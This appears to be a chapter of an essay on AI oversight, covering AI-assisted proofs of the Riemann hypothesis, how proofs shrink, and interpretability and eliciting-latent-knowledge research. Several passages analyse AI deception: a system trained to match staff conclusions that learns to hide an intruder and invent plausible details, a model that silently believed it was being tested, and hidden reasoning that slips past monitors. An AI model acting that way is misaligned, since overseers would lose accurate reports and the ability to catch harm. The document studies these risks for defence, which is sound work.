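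*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Bartosz Naskręcki's atlas of the argument, roughly outlines the proof in three sentences. Someone who has taken a course in complex analysis can follow much of the outline.

The proof takes a certain sum over the primes up to x and subtracts its expected size. The hard part is showing that, for any small ε, the difference stays below x^(1/2 + 9ε) throughout certain ranges of x, and that such ranges occur arbitrarily far out. The rest follows by fairly standard methods. A zero with real part 0.6, for example, would make the difference swing up and down by roughly x^0.6. At x = 10^100 the swings would be around 10^60, but with ε = 0.001 the bound is only about 10^51. So no such zero exists, and the same reasoning excludes any zero with real part greater than 1/2. Apart from the known exceptions, a symmetry of the zeta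 function pairs each zero to the left of 1/2 with one to the right, so the zeros on the left are excluded too.

Naskręcki's project had computers check this easier part separately, assuming the ceiling holds. Proving the ceiling requires chains of about √x "theta lifts", each of which turns one highly symmetric function into another, and a good deal of modern algebraic number theory. The human-readable accounts run into trouble in this proof.

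Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, posted the first long draft on 21 November. It had 164 pages, and the next day's version had 265. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes it as a working draft written with Claude, Codex and Gemini. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from an inequality called (M), an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two estimates, which it proves from published theorems. It reduces (M) to thirteen numbered hypotheses but proves none of them outright, so it doesn't prove (M).

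According to McBurnett, two shorter accounts had appeared by the end of the month. Rubinstein wrote a 45-page outline of Sernau's shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University produced a 73-page account, drafted by Claude, that specifies which steps are still taken on trust.

On 2 December, Olga Holtz posted *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), which gives a short derivation of the hypothesis from an average of a sum over primes, sampled only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. Holtz puts the remaining arithmetic into a single estimate, in a form that doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. But the paper doesn't derive the arithmetic bound that this estimate requires, so it too leaves out the hard part.

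In the ten days after Rubinstein's second version, the unproved part of the human-readable argument went from thirteen hypotheses to one estimate. This is progress in organising the proof, but one estimate can easily be as hard to prove as thirteen hypotheses. Although the outline is shorter, it's much less clear that the hardest part of the proof has become shorter for a human reader.

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft of a rival proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. About ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean. McBurnett reports that they found 293 statements that were false as printed, and that the whole argument depended on one missing step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The rest of the draft therefore gave readers no evidence about whether the hypothesis is true.

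Holtz's derivation is much better supported because the Lean proof covers the missing bound. The compact edition of the Lean proof includes everything it needs that Mathlib doesn't contain, so the hard core takes at most 76,000 lines. Jay reports that the final argument made up only 6.6% of the original proof, and that the rest built tools for it, many of them established theories that Mathlib lacked. If that share applies to lines of code, the final argument originally took nearly a million lines, so it must have shrunk at least twelvefold in the compact edition.

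So the hardest part of the proof did get shorter, at least for machines, and people may need more time to turn the shorter version into prose. The only complete versions still appear to be in Lean, but the first of them was barely two weeks old when Holtz's paper appeared. According to Torres's summary of his reaction, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected distilling the ideas to take years.

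People can also start using a proof before they fully understand it. Within ten days of the announcement, the company Axiom extended the method to a version of the hypothesis for whole families of number systems. So far, the extension depends on three published theorems that Axiom has not formalised.

### A smaller result that people caught up with

Mathematicians have had longer to work on an earlier result of Alpöge's about the same zeros. In August 2026, he and Ralph Furman used Claude to prove that slightly more than two-thirds of the zeros have real part 1/2. The previous record was slightly more than 5/12.

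In September Youness Lamzouri posted a new proof of the two-thirds bound. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites this proof. Another proof followed in November. Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, derives the bound from two papers published about 25 years earlier, one by Enrico Bombieri and one by Ram Murty and Alexandru Zaharescu. Ye asks whether someone could have combined them at the time and proved the result 26 years before Claude.

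It seems that long first proofs can in principle become short, which is encouraging for overseers. An AI system had gone well past the human record, and its conclusion turned out to be quite close to things experts already accepted. But a short argument can still be very hard to find. Ye already knew that the bound was true and roughly how large it was, which made it far easier to pick out the right two papers from the literature.

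This also makes the Riemann hypothesis less representative than it may seem. Building a new proof from old papers is a suitable way to modestly improve a known result, but no one who had read those papers had managed to prove the full hypothesis.

### Proofs that were short to begin with

The AI-assisted counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture needed no shortening, since it fits in 216 characters. The conjecture says that if a certain determinant, which measures how a polynomial map stretches space, has the same nonzero value everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo the map. One can check such a counterexample by calculating the determinant and then finding two different points that the map sends to the same place, since no map can undo that.

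The mathematician Terence Tao then published what he called a digestion of the example. It is far longer than 216 characters because it discusses where such an example could come from. Tao thought a brute-force search was very unlikely to have found it. In this case the justification was short from the start, and the longer explanation came later. Someone who measured only the length of the explanation would get the direction of change wrong.

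A single example can't disprove every false conjecture. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which limits how quickly the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow as one adds points to a plane. One arrangement of points can't show how quickly that number grows, so a disproof needs an argument about an infinite family of arrangements. Nine outside mathematicians checked the model's argument, so people who already knew the area could evidently follow it. A companion paper is available for readers who want more than the bare argument.

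The proof that the Euler equations for a frictionless fluid can produce infinite speeds is closer to the Riemann case. Tristan Buckmaster, Alpöge and Matei Coiculescu released it in November 2026 with heavy help from AI, and the first text was barely readable. They released a computer-checkable version with it, so readers could again be confident in the result before they could follow the proof.

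### How older proofs shrank

Mathematicians were shortening proofs long before AI. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a 500-page proof that no general formula built from arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Most of his contemporaries ignored it, and in 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved the same result in six pages.

The apparent eightyfold reduction in 25 years rests on a comparison that isn't entirely fair. Ruffini's proof had a gap that Abel's filled, so the longer text proved less. Abel was also paying for the printing, so he condensed his argument severely, and he published a fuller version two years later. Today a lecturer can prove the theorem in a page or two at the end of a course on Galois theory. The course takes months, but its students can use the same concepts for many other theorems. As in the earlier arithmetic on lattice theory, reusable concepts make proofs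 shorter, but this only helps people who have taken the course.

The proof of the classification of finite simple groups has shrunk much less. These groups are the building blocks of all finite symmetries, and the original proof that the list of them is complete fills well over 10,000 pages in hundreds of articles. Mathematicians announced it as finished in the early 1980s, but one part had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed in 2004 with more than 1,000 further pages. Daniel Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon planned a second-generation proof, which they expected to take about 5,000 pages, and its first volume appeared in 1994. Halving the length has taken specialists several decades.

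One major ingredient has hardly shrunk. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson took 255 pages to prove that every finite group with an odd number of elements is "solvable", which roughly means that one can build it from the simplest kind of group. Other mathematicians later simplified many parts of the argument and published the revised proof in two books. It follows the same overall plan and is about as long as the original, though it goes through the steps more slowly. Experts have had sixty years to shorten the proof, so either the theorem needs a few hundred pages or the idea that would shorten it is very hard to find.

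The solution to the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is probably the best candidate for a result whose proof has to be long. The problem asks whether one can colour the numbers from 1 to n red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed with a computer that this is possible up to 7,824 and impossible from 7,825 on. To prove that it is possible, they needed only a list of 7,824 colours, which a laptop can check in moments. The proof that it is impossible from 7,825 on took up about 200 terabytes, which they compressed to 68 gigabytes.

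There may be no humanly understandable reason why the number is 7,825. Nobody has shown this, and as discussed earlier, logicians have very few tools for showing that a natural statement lacks a short proof. But proofs seem to shrink a lot when someone finds a concept that covers many cases at once, as Galois theory did for equations. A proof that works by checking every one of a set of unrelated cases is much less likely to shrink this way.

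New proofs have been getting longer even though individual proofs shrink over time, because mathematicians keep moving on to harder questions. As a rule of thumb, 100 pages was unusually long for a proof in 1900, 200 pages in 1950 and 500 in 2000. Similarly, if each argument from an AI system becomes short within a few years, but every new decision comes with a new argument, an overseer will always be dealing with the long versions. A shorter version helps her decide only if it arrives in time. Abel's version took 25 years to arrive and Sernau's took five days, so AI could help her a great deal even if first proofs keep getting longer.

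### From lines of Lean to pages of prose

Lean code and journal pages are different units, so comparing the Riemann proof with these older ones requires a conversion. The usual one is the de Bruijn factor, after Nicolaas de Bruijn, who designed an early language for formal proofs:

$$\text{de Bruijn factor} = \frac{\text{length of the formal proof}}{\text{length of the same proof in ordinary mathematical prose}}$$

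Around 2000, Freek Wiedijk measured the de Bruijn factor, the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the ordinary mathematical text, for several texts. He got values of about four, after compressing the files so that long variable names wouldn't count. De Bruijn expected the factor to stay roughly constant as the mathematics becomes more advanced. If this is right, writing a proof out for a machine lengthens it only by a roughly fixed multiple, whereas removing its lemmas can lengthen it far more.

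The factor provides a check on Alpöge's page counts. If a printed page holds 50 lines of Lean, the 14.7 million lines would fill 294,000 pages. That is about 4.9 times 60,000 pages of prose, which is close to Wiedijk's figure, but only about 1.2 times 250,000 pages. The second ratio is low enough that people should perhaps have suspected the 250,000 figure was a joke.

It also suggests how long a complete prose version might be today. Using the 250,000-page figure, Jay estimated that the compact edition corresponds to just under 1,300 pages. The same calculation with 60,000 pages gives about 310, and a factor of four gives 380. These are rough guesses, and they may be too low because Sernau's group packed as much as possible into each line. However, a prose version could be shortened by citing published theorems that the Lean proof has to establish.

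A few hundred pages would not be unusual for a major theorem. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took about 130 pages, including a joint paper with Richard Taylor, and relied on a large body of earlier work. Rubinstein's draft is already 265 pages long and doesn't include a proof of the thirteen hypotheses. The draft follows the original proof rather than the shortened one, so its length doesn't contradict the estimate of 310 pages for everything, but that estimate looks optimistic.

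### The first proof and the right proof

Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) distinguishes a result's "first proof" from its "right proof", a distinction that fits most of these cases. Mathematicians give a result its right proof in the last stage of its life, "canonicalization", when they also restate it in its natural generality and connect it to neighbouring results. Tao thinks this stage is the slowest and the one in which AI tools can help least, because it requires a broad consensus about what matters.

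Sernau's rewrite is only partly a counterexample. It shows that AI can help people shorten a proof very quickly when a computer can check each attempt. But finding 76,000 lines that a computer accepts doesn't require anyone to agree on which ideas matter, and Holtz's paper and the two Rubinstein accounts are still experiments in how to set up the argument. Alpöge expects more such experiments, since he thinks the proof's difficulty is a sign that mathematicians lack the right concepts.

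There may also be too many first proofs for people to shorten. Torres notes that OpenAI released 377 results in October 2026, most of them from a single prompt. The Riemann hypothesis attracted many volunteers because it was the most famous open problem in mathematics. A little-known result on OpenAI's list will probably keep its first proof for a long time, even if a shorter one exists.

One possible response is to expand proofs on demand. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) suggests replacing phrases such as "the proof is left to the reader" with a call to a language model, which would produce both a readable justification and one that a computer can check. The published proof could then be quite short, and each reader would expand only the steps they couldn't follow. This resembles the recursive debate in which Alice expands only the disputed step, except that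 the reader chooses the step and a computer checks the result. An outsider, however, would still have to expand nearly every step.

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede object to proofs that nobody understands. De Toffoli had argued earlier that mathematical justification has to be shareable, so that people with suitable training can grasp the argument and defend it against challenges. By that standard, Alpöge's proof as it stood on 21 November was a very reliable sign that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but it did not yet do what mathematicians want a proof to do.

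How much this matters to an overseer depends on what she needs. The head of security could act on a machine-checked attack on her cipher without anyone understanding it, just as mathematicians can now rely on the Riemann hypothesis in other work. But if nobody knew why the attack worked, nobody could tell her whether the hospital's other ciphers had the same weakness, and she would have to ask the system about each one. Understanding takes a lot of work, but unlike verification alone, it can save steps on later decisions.

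### Why theorems may be poor stand-ins for decisions

People can spend decades on a theorem's proof because the theorem remains true, but the head of security must decide about the cipher by Friday. Even the five days that Sernau's group took would have been two days too long, though an attack on one cipher should be much easier to rewrite than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Mathematical proof also requires an unusually high standard of evidence. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis has to rule out every nontrivial zero off the critical line, and a single gap invalidates it. The head of security often needs only enough evidence to judge whether a probability is above or below a threshold. In this respect, the mathematical cases overstate how long an explanation has to be for most decisions.

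In other respects, the mathematical examples probably make explanations look shorter than they would be elsewhere. Mathematicians choose problems partly because they hope to find a unifying idea, and problems become famous when many people think such an idea would be worth finding. Practical decisions aren't selected this way. A plan to move forty clinics to a new records system may be risky because one clinic has an old scanner, another has an unusual contract with its laboratory, and a third loses its internet connection when it rains. No single concept covers all three problems. An argument that the plan is safe would have to check each clinic separately, so it would resemble the proof for the colouring problem more than the proof of Abel's theorem.

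Mathematicians could also rewrite a proof quickly and safely because software could check the result. Rubinstein used a tool to compare the theorem statements and six kernels to check the proof, and confirmed in about five hours that the compact edition proves exactly the same five theorems as the original. Sernau's group could therefore let Claude change almost everything about the argument without risking a change to the conclusion. If an AI system cut its case for the clinic plan from a million steps to fifty, the head of security would have no such tool for checking whether the scanner was still in it.

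## Whether an overseer can know that a short summary leaves nothing out

Suppose the system cuts its case for the clinic plan from a million steps to fifty. All fifty can be true, and the head of security can still choose wrongly because they leave out the old scanner. A summary is complete for a decision if no true fact the system could add would change which option she should choose. A complete summary can be very short. But completeness depends on what the summary omits, so she can't establish it by checking what the summary includes, however carefully.

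*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* takes an example from *The Power Broker*, Robert Caro's biography of the New York planner Robert Moses. Moses held no elected office, but he drafted state laws, and a few phrases in them gave him powers that the legislators who sponsored and passed the laws did not notice. In one case, a 1924 bill let a new park commission on Long Island acquire land by "appropriation". Legislators normally used that word for setting money aside, but in an older conservation law that the bill referred to, it meant that the state could take land first and deal with the owner's claim for payment later.

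"This bill creates a commission to build parks on Long Island" would have been an accurate summary, and one more sentence would have brought it much closer to complete. The summary could have stayed short, but the legislators had no one who both knew what the phrase did and wanted to tell them. For laws that an AI system drafts, Brown-Cohen and Irving hope to fill that role with an equally skilled opponent. This suits omissions well, because the opponent only has to show the legislators the phrase and the older law. As in other debates, though, an opponent's failure to object is reassuring only to the extent that the opponent can find flaws.

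### Consequences that the overseer can't check

An AI system may foresee consequences that its overseer couldn't check even if the system reported them. Paul Christiano calls this inaccessible information. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates the idea with a world that has machine learning but not Newton's mechanics. People there train a model on a few hundred days of observations, and it accurately predicts where the planets will appear many days ahead. They can check each prediction by looking at the sky, but they have no similar way to check what the model has learned about why the planets move as they do. Rewarding good predictions also doesn't train the model to report what it has learned.

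Anyone can check a prediction of what a hospital's access log will show tomorrow, but they may not be able to check whether somebody is copying the records, because a skilled intruder edits the log. An AI system that predicts the log well may have worked out that there is an intruder, and its summary could leave that out.

Researchers call the problem of getting a model to report such things "eliciting latent knowledge". Suppose the hospital trains the system on 10,000 past incidents and rewards it whenever its answer matches what the staff concluded. The system could learn to report what it believes happened or to predict what the staff would conclude. If the staff were always right, both would earn the same reward. If intruders fooled the staff in 50 cases, honest reporting would match 9,950 conclusions and prediction would match all 10,000, so training would favour prediction. Asking for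 more detail may not help, because a system that can predict what the staff will believe can also invent details they will find plausible.

In a report on this problem, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, says it is unsatisfied with any training method if it can see a plausible way it could eventually fail. ARC admits that this standard may make it miss methods that would work because of structure in real models. A method that fails ARC's test might therefore still produce honest reports in practice, but the head of security would have no independent way to tell.

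### Measuring what an explanation omits

Researchers can measure how much an explanation of a very small model omits. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. These models are tiny versions of the networks behind language models. On average, they get 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs right.

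A one-sentence summary of the method is that a model gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next number down, then copies whatever it attends to. The summary leaves out many small effects, such as a slight influence of the order in which the numbers appear.

Gross and colleagues used the explanation to prove that a model's accuracy can't be below a certain figure. Wherever the explanation doesn't cover part of the model, the proof assumes that this part does as much damage as it could. An explanation with serious omissions therefore earns a poor guarantee. They wrote 102 proof strategies and estimated each proof's length by the arithmetic operations a computer needs to carry it out. These are three of them, with guarantees averaged over the 151 models:

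| How the proof treats the model | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| As a black box, trying every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| As three separate parts, with each part checked by brute force | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| According to the full explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

Knowing the model's three parts makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy it guarantees by less than five percentage points. The proof is shorter because it checks only simple inputs. The model must be right on an input if it is right on every related input that contains only the largest number, the last number and at most one other. Using the rest of the explanation shortens the proof by another factor of 16 but lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points. The drop would have been 60 points without an algebraic trick that adds up two sources of error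 more carefully.

The reduction in computation would be much larger on bigger problems. With ten numbers instead of four, the black-box proof would require trying about 10^18 inputs, while the second proof would need only about six times as many operations as before. A computer does all this work, so even the longest proof would add little to what the head of security has to read.

A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy leaves about 790,000 inputs on which the model might be wrong, although it actually fails on only about 13,000. If a single input could expose the patient records, the overseer would want to know about it, and she couldn't learn that from a bound on average accuracy. Gross and colleagues' general method can use measures other than accuracy, but someone would first have to define "exposes the records" mathematically.

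Gross and colleagues also found an obstacle that may get worse in larger models. When they simplified several matrices separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude above the real error, too high to be useful. For example, if each of 60 layers could at worst double an error of one millionth, the worst-case error after the last layer would be about a trillion, even if the errors nearly always cancel. The researchers suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why the errors cancel. If so, an explanation could leave out nothing that matters, but nobody could prove it without a lot of computation.

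*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations of neural networks, because a good explanation should give both a shorter proof and a tighter bound. It cites a 2024 follow-up by Wu and colleagues, who studied one-hidden-layer networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Using their explanation, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, about three times faster than by brute force. Explanations from earlier research gave no useful guarantee. This is progress on telling complete explanations from incomplete ones, but the networks are still tiny.

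### Whether striking behaviour always has a reason

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might assume typical errors instead of the worst ones. ARC, which funded their research, has been trying to make this kind of reasoning rigorous. It starts from a principle that the mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed: if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10%, Gowers would expect someone to be able to explain why.

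The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a conjecture about reversible circuits. Such a circuit C converts each string of 3n bits into another string of 3n bits and never sends two strings to the same place. The coincidence is

$$P(C):\ \text{no input ending in } n \text{ zeros gives an output ending in } n \text{ zeros}$$

With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the outputs were random, about 1,000 of these inputs would produce outputs that also end in ten zeros, and the chance that none would is around 10^−445. Yet some circuits never produce such an output from these inputs, for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the ten zeros into ten ones.

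According to the conjecture, there is a fast program V that reads a circuit together with a piece of "advice". For every circuit with property P, some advice of reasonable length makes V accept. For 99% of random circuits, no advice does. ("Fast" and "reasonable" both mean polynomial in the size of the circuit.)

P resembles the safety claims an overseer cares about. If ten zeros at the end of an input mark a request from an outsider, and ten zeros at the end of an output mark a released patient record, P means that no outsider's request releases a record. The advice would be the reason why. If the conjecture required 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. ARC's version may be true even if they are right, because V can sometimes accept a circuit that lacks the property. For example, a circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and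 scrambles the rest has roughly a 37% chance of satisfying P by luck. V has to accept the circuits of this kind that satisfy P, and it will probably also accept many that don't.

If the conjecture is true, every strikingly safe circuit has evidence that nothing goes wrong, in a form that a computer can check. That would help in the bounded regime, but less than it might seem. The Alignment Research Center thinks the advice need only be slightly longer than the circuit, but for a large neural network that would still be far too long for a person to read. Nor is the Center looking for explanations that people can understand. The head of security would have to trust V's verdict, which would be weaker than a proof. The 99% also refers to random circuits, and a system trying to mislead her wouldn't choose its circuits at random. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that,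 with a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies an arbitrarily stronger version of itself, but this presumably doesn't remove the concern about deliberately chosen circuits.

If the conjecture is false, some circuits are safe for no reason that anyone could check in a reasonable time. An overseer could only test such a circuit or trust whoever built it. ARC writes that it might then lose confidence that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change direction, unless the conjecture failed because of a flaw in how ARC stated it.

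Overseers probably shouldn't wait for the conjecture to be settled. If NP = coNP, the conjecture is true, so refuting it would prove that NP and coNP differ, and therefore that P and NP differ. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, marvelled at the many theorems OpenAI had just released but noted that none brought P versus NP any closer to a solution. And ARC suspects that even if the conjecture is true, it can't be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics.

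The practical aim of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is to analyse a model's weights and estimate how often it would cause a catastrophe, without having to see one in testing. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer reports that ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple type of network more efficiently than running the network on samples. The algorithm works for typical random weights, but training gives weights structure, and Winer says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning such structure into advice.

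Winer also describes a worst case, in which a model's weights hide an algorithm so thoroughly that studying the finished model would be hopeless. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled this well, so that nobody can feasibly learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms. A hospital that buys a finished model can't do this, so it might have to rely on the developer's records.

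### Reading what a model is thinking

Most interpretability researchers work on real language models and accept weaker guarantees, and two leading groups have become less ambitious about complete accounts. Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team has moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure progress. Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, and now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Complete accounts have proved difficult to produce, but translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable.

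The second approach comes close to testing a summary for omissions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model. The first turns a list of numbers from inside the model into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match, so a description that leaves out a lot should score badly. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

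A good match still doesn't guarantee that the head of security would learn what she needs. The training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or readable, so the two copies might come to use phrases that encode more than a person could read in them. The numbers that the second copy fails to rebuild could also be the important ones, just as a copy of Moses's bill with 99% of the words right could be missing "appropriation". Anthropic already runs monitors that rely on such tools, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. The need for them is growing because, Lindsey reports, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

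Some people still seek fuller accounts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative directions separately. Roughly 90% of these directions had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model interpretable.

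Cammarata warns against reading too much into the exact percentages, but even the optimistic end of the range would leave 20,000 cases in every million unexplained. Knowing what every neuron does wouldn't be enough either. Deception depends on how the parts interact, so no single neuron can be deceptive, as Winer points out, and the words in Moses's bill were likewise harmless individually.

### Making a summary complete

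An overseer who can't prove that a summary is complete can sometimes make it complete by ruling out everything it doesn't list. The legislature could have listed the park commission's powers and added that the commission had no others. Similarly, a hospital can use a firewall that blocks every connection not on a list. If the firewall works, anything the system left out of its summary has no effect. However, the list will also block useful things that nobody thought to include. The overseer must also understand the items on the list, and the legislature's list could easily have included "appropriation".

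It is easiest to know that a short summary is complete when a decision can affect the world in only a few ways. If the system controls the heating on one ward, and a mechanical stop keeps the temperature between 18 and 24 °C, the head of security can work out the worst it could do to the patients without asking it. A far more capable system would be limited to the same range. A plan that affects staff, patients, suppliers and the law has many more consequences to cover. Nayebi, in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment as a group of agents who must roughly agree on a set of objectives. Once there are enough agents or objectives, some overhead is unavoidable, however rational the agents are and however much computing power they have. This suggests that complete summaries would have to get longer if more capable systems proposed plans that affect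 more of what people care about, but could stay short if those systems kept to narrow tasks.

Reversible decisions are also fairly easy, because the head of security can tolerate an omission if she can undo the decision. The new network, with its $2 million benefit, was worth approving only if the chance of failure was below 2%. If she could restore the old network within a day, for $200,000, that threshold would rise to 91%. The clinic plan might also be reversible. The hospital could move one clinic at a time and keep the old records system running, so the scanner would cause trouble at a single clinic before anyone moved the other thirty-nine.

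This works only for harm that shows up in time and can be undone. She can't make a thief forget a patient's records, and restoring the old network doesn't help if the new one has been leaking data unnoticed for a year. For decisions like these, and for one-off decisions with many effects, nobody has an easy way to show that a summary is complete.

A decision can also look more reversible than it is. Legislators may have assumed that they could always take back Moses's powers. According to Caro, Moses later wrote his bridge authority's powers into its contracts with bondholders. The US Constitution forbids states to impair contracts, so the legislature could no longer simply repeal those powers.

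## Whether people can learn what superhuman systems know

An overseer who has already learned a system's concepts can follow its next argument in fewer steps, just as the legislators who passed Moses's bill would have needed hardly any explanation if they had known what "appropriation" meant in the older law. But people may not be able to learn those concepts, or may not keep up as the system improves. Much of the evidence comes from board games, because programs have outplayed people at them for years and it is easy to measure whether people's play has improved.

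### Teaching chess grandmasters new ideas

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that it still developed many human chess concepts, which researchers could accurately predict from the activity inside its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

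Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the line it preferred with lines it rejected, and looked for a vector v in the network's internal activity that scored higher along the preferred line:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every move } t$$

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activity on the preferred and rejected lines. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of v's entries keeps most entries at zero, so each concept stays fairly simple. The researchers looked for advanced concepts in positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

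They then filtered the concepts in two stages. For each concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating that concept. They trained this student on some of the positions and tested it on the others, to see whether it learned more than it would from random positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. The second stage kept only concepts that were easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from grandmasters' games, which removed 27.1% of those remaining. Out of every 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would survive both stages.

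Each grandmaster tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts in words. The scores count how often the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
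| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near the enemy king, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the king enough for AlphaZero to give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, a sacrifice that would otherwise have lost. Strong players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but this combination surprised them.

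Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, since the results for the 13 concepts imply at least 0.3, but even with an error of 0.3 the gain would be more than chance usually produces. The lack of a control group is a bigger problem, because the new puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have just learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues present the study only as a proof of concept.

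The filtering also limits what the result can show about a widening gap. Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples, so the grandmasters never saw the kind of concept that would be hardest to teach. Many of the discarded vectors, which made up 97.6% of the total, may have been noise or may have applied to a single position, so that figure does not measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond people. The experiment also provides no estimate of how much of AlphaZero's advantage people could learn.

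There are some signs that stronger play relies on less familiar concepts. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but with only 50–65% accuracy from its deeper ones. The deeper layers might still contain those concepts in a form that was harder to detect.

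The teaching method matters for oversight because it doesn't need an argument. A system that recognises weak lattices at sight may have no chain of steps to offer the head of security, but it could show her examples and then test her on new ones. She would need an independent way to mark the test, though. In the grandmasters' puzzles, AlphaZero's move counted as correct, and an overseer taught that way would also learn the system's mistakes.

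### Go players after 2016

Professional Go players have provided a much larger experiment. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and from 2017 anyone could download programs stronger than any professional. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used one such program, KataGo, to grade 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. The study compared KataGo's estimate of the player's winning chances after each move with its estimate for the best move available. The quality of play hardly changed for the first 66 years and then rose sharply.

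Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. Before the programs arrived, a move that left known sequences lowered the player's winning chances by about 0.6 percentage points more than other moves did. Afterwards, the difference was about 0.1 percentage points.

Memorisation explains at most part of this. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% improved too. Moves after the twentieth also improved, even though by then 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Players also replied better when an opponent departed from the program's recommendations. They had apparently learned something general enough to use in unfamiliar positions.

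In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) compared 749,190 moves by professional Go players from 2015 to 2019 with the moves a Go program rated best. Before the public release of such programs, the average professional move lowered the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's best move. After the release, that gap shrank by 0.76 points, or about 30%, with larger gains among younger players and early in the game. The programs gave winning chances for each move but no reasons, so players had to work out the reasons themselves or do without them.

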